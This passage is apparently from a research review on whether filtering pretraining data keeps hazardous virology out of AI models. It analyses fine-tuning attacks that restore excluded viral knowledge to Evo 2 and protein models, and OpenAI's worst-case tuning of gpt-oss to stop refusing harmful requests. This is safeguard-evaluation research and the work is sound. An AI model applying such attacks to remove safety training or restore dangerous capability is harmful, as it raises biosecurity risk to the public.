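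The probes provide weaker evidence than this suggests, because they had learned from measurements of the very viruses on which the researchers tested them. As a control, Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that is not designed for genomes. Evo 2's scores were 53% higher on mutations and 77% higher on lethality, which puts Llama's at about:

0.159 / 1.53 ≈ 0.10 for mutations

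0.46 / 1.77 ≈ 0.26 for lethality

A model with no special training in genetics reached more than half of Evo 2's score on both tests. Close relatives of the test strains in the training examples may also have raised the influenza probe's score. Ye and colleagues warn that random splits of viral data can inflate scores in this way.

Evo 2's remaining advantage over Llama shows that its activations carry useful information about viral genomes. That information could be general knowledge of DNA and proteins, since viruses use their hosts' machinery to make proteins and so follow much the same genetic code. Comparing Evo 2 with an unfiltered version would show how much viral knowledge the filter kept out, but for this Wei and colleagues had only ESM 2, which differs from Evo 2 in its design and training data. They also trained a probe on Evo 2 with laboratory measurements but used ESM 2's rankings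 without such training, which gave Evo 2 an advantage.

### A second attack on Evo 2

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) used a different control in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on 110 genomes of harmful human viruses and another on bacteriophage genomes, which separates the effect of the excluded data from that of extra training on viruses in general. The table gives median perplexity.

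| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 human viruses | 12 held-back human viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on bacteriophages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

Before fine-tuning, the model did little better than the value of 4 that comes from knowing nothing. Fine-tuning on the human viruses helped greatly with those viruses but only slightly with the others. On a logarithmic scale, the fraction of the improvement over the bacteriophage control that carried over was about:

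ln(3.73 / 3.55) / ln(3.73 / 2.16) ≈ 9%

With only 12 test genomes, even that difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with the fast recovery in BioRiskEval, because the model there had trained on thousands of sequences from the same genus as the test species, while here it had trained on 110 genomes from many kinds of virus.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could pick out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, although none had trained on that virus. They measured the chance that a model ranks such a mutation above one without this effect. The version fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, while the other two did no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8. The researchers had shortened the stretch of DNA that Evo 2 could read at once from a million letters to 4,096, so the full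 model might do better.

The attack no longer requires much expertise. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how a non-expert in biology used an AI coding agent to fine-tune Evo 2 on excluded viruses in a weekend. GovAI thinks the risk of misuse is probably low because other public models already outperform this one.

Arc Institute's published response is limited. In its March 2026 post *Evo 2*, Arc repeats that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions on human viruses, and reports that its attempts to generate disease-causing viral proteins gave "effectively random" sequences. Arc accepts that more capable models will need further safety work but does not discuss the fine-tuning studies. Jaspreet Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard worked on Evo 2 and also helped carry out the attack with the bacteriophage control.

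### Protein models with an unfiltered twin

In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made the comparison missing for Evo 2, though on a different kind of model, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained ESM-2-style protein models from scratch, with 8 million to 3 billion weights, on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on how well they predicted others.

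The comparison shows how much a model can learn about viruses from everything else. As the unfiltered models grew from the smallest size to the largest, their correlation with measured mutation effects on viral proteins rose by 0.196. Models trained without any proteins labelled as viral improved by 0.071:

0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 36%

So about a third of the improvement from scale didn't require viral data, although the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). Leaving out a class of data removes only what a model would have learned from it and can't learn from the remaining data. Most of the filter's effect was on retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, and several other families showed almost none.

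The twin also changes how a recovery looks. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. That gap must therefore have been about 0.073 / 0.63 ≈ 0.116. But the unfiltered model also improved when it received the same fine-tuning, and it stayed 0.091 ahead. On a like-for-like comparison, the gap shrank by only about a fifth:

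(0.116 − 0.091) / 0.116 ≈ 22%

Most of what looked like recovered knowledge of viruses was an improvement that any such model would have gained from the training.

Retraining on the viral proteins themselves restored nearly all the lost performance, and for the largest model it cost less than $80 in computing time. Larger models needed more tokens to recover. Maiwald and colleagues explain that these models learned faster but had a wider gap to close. In Glarou and Jaggi's medical models, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering instead fell slightly with size. Maiwald and colleagues assumed that an attacker already has the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most relevant sequences are public.

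### From genomes to factual text

Data on related viruses can teach a model about an excluded virus because the viruses share ancestors, and mutations that would stop a virus from working do not survive. Many facts, such as the unrelated dates in Deeb and Roger's test, have no related facts from which a model could learn them. Similarly, retraining the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not improve their scores on hazardous biology.

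Methods and explanations are more like genomes, because a paper on a harmless organism may describe a technique that also works on a dangerous one. How much of the missing text a model can work out probably depends on how similar the remaining text is, as it does with viruses. In the protein models, filtering out some viral families had little effect on the rest. Researchers could test this for text by filtering out a branch of medicine, retraining the model on half of that branch's diseases and asking it about the other half.

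The material to exclude is also easier to identify in genomic data than in text. Public databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a developer can exclude viruses by taxonomy. A text filter has to classify documents by topic, and its errors leave some of the unwanted material in the training data. The exclusion in Evo 2 is therefore cleaner than language model developers can usually achieve.

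### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion weights. It had filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous biology, using GPT-4o's filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. It also cut several collections of biology text by about half.

Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely.

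In one round of this training, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero without loss of general ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to solve public and internal exercises. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model no longer refused and could search the web. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight rival. The cybersecurity training produced little improvement. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task without hints.

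OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded the attacked model did not reach its "High" risk level. In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The card also reports that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models in the same way, so they may have underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

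### How much did the filter contribute?

Those comparisons helped OpenAI decide whether the release would add much to the risk from models already available. They do not show whether the filter worked, because its contribution is a difference between two scores:

contribution = score of an unfiltered twin after the attack − score of gpt-oss after the attack

OpenAI measured only the second score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gpt-oss scores 40% after the attack. If an unfiltered twin would have scored 60%, the filter lowered the score by 20 points. If the twin would also have scored 40%, the filter made no difference, and the low score reflects the limits of the model or the attack. O'Brien and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they had trained such a twin.

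The closest substitute was o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which scored about the same as gpt-oss on general tests but had not had its biology text cut in the same way. After similar training against refusals, the two also did about equally well on biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the cut had no substantial effect. But the models may differ in many other ways, and one of those differences could have offset an effect of the cut. The comparison also concerns the halved collections, and it is little evidence about the filter for hazardous material unless o4-mini was trained without such a filter.

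Halving a collection should not be expected to remove much anyway. In Kandpal and colleagues' study of rare facts, a model's accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in the number of relevant documents. If the same trend held here, losing half the documents would cost about:

10 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3 points

Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not gain much by giving gpt-oss more biology text, because filtering seems to have made so little difference. Their attack was expensive and used OpenAI's best training methods, but it left out the most direct test of the filter, which was to restore the documents it had removed. They acknowledge that they did not try this and that it might have raised the scores further.
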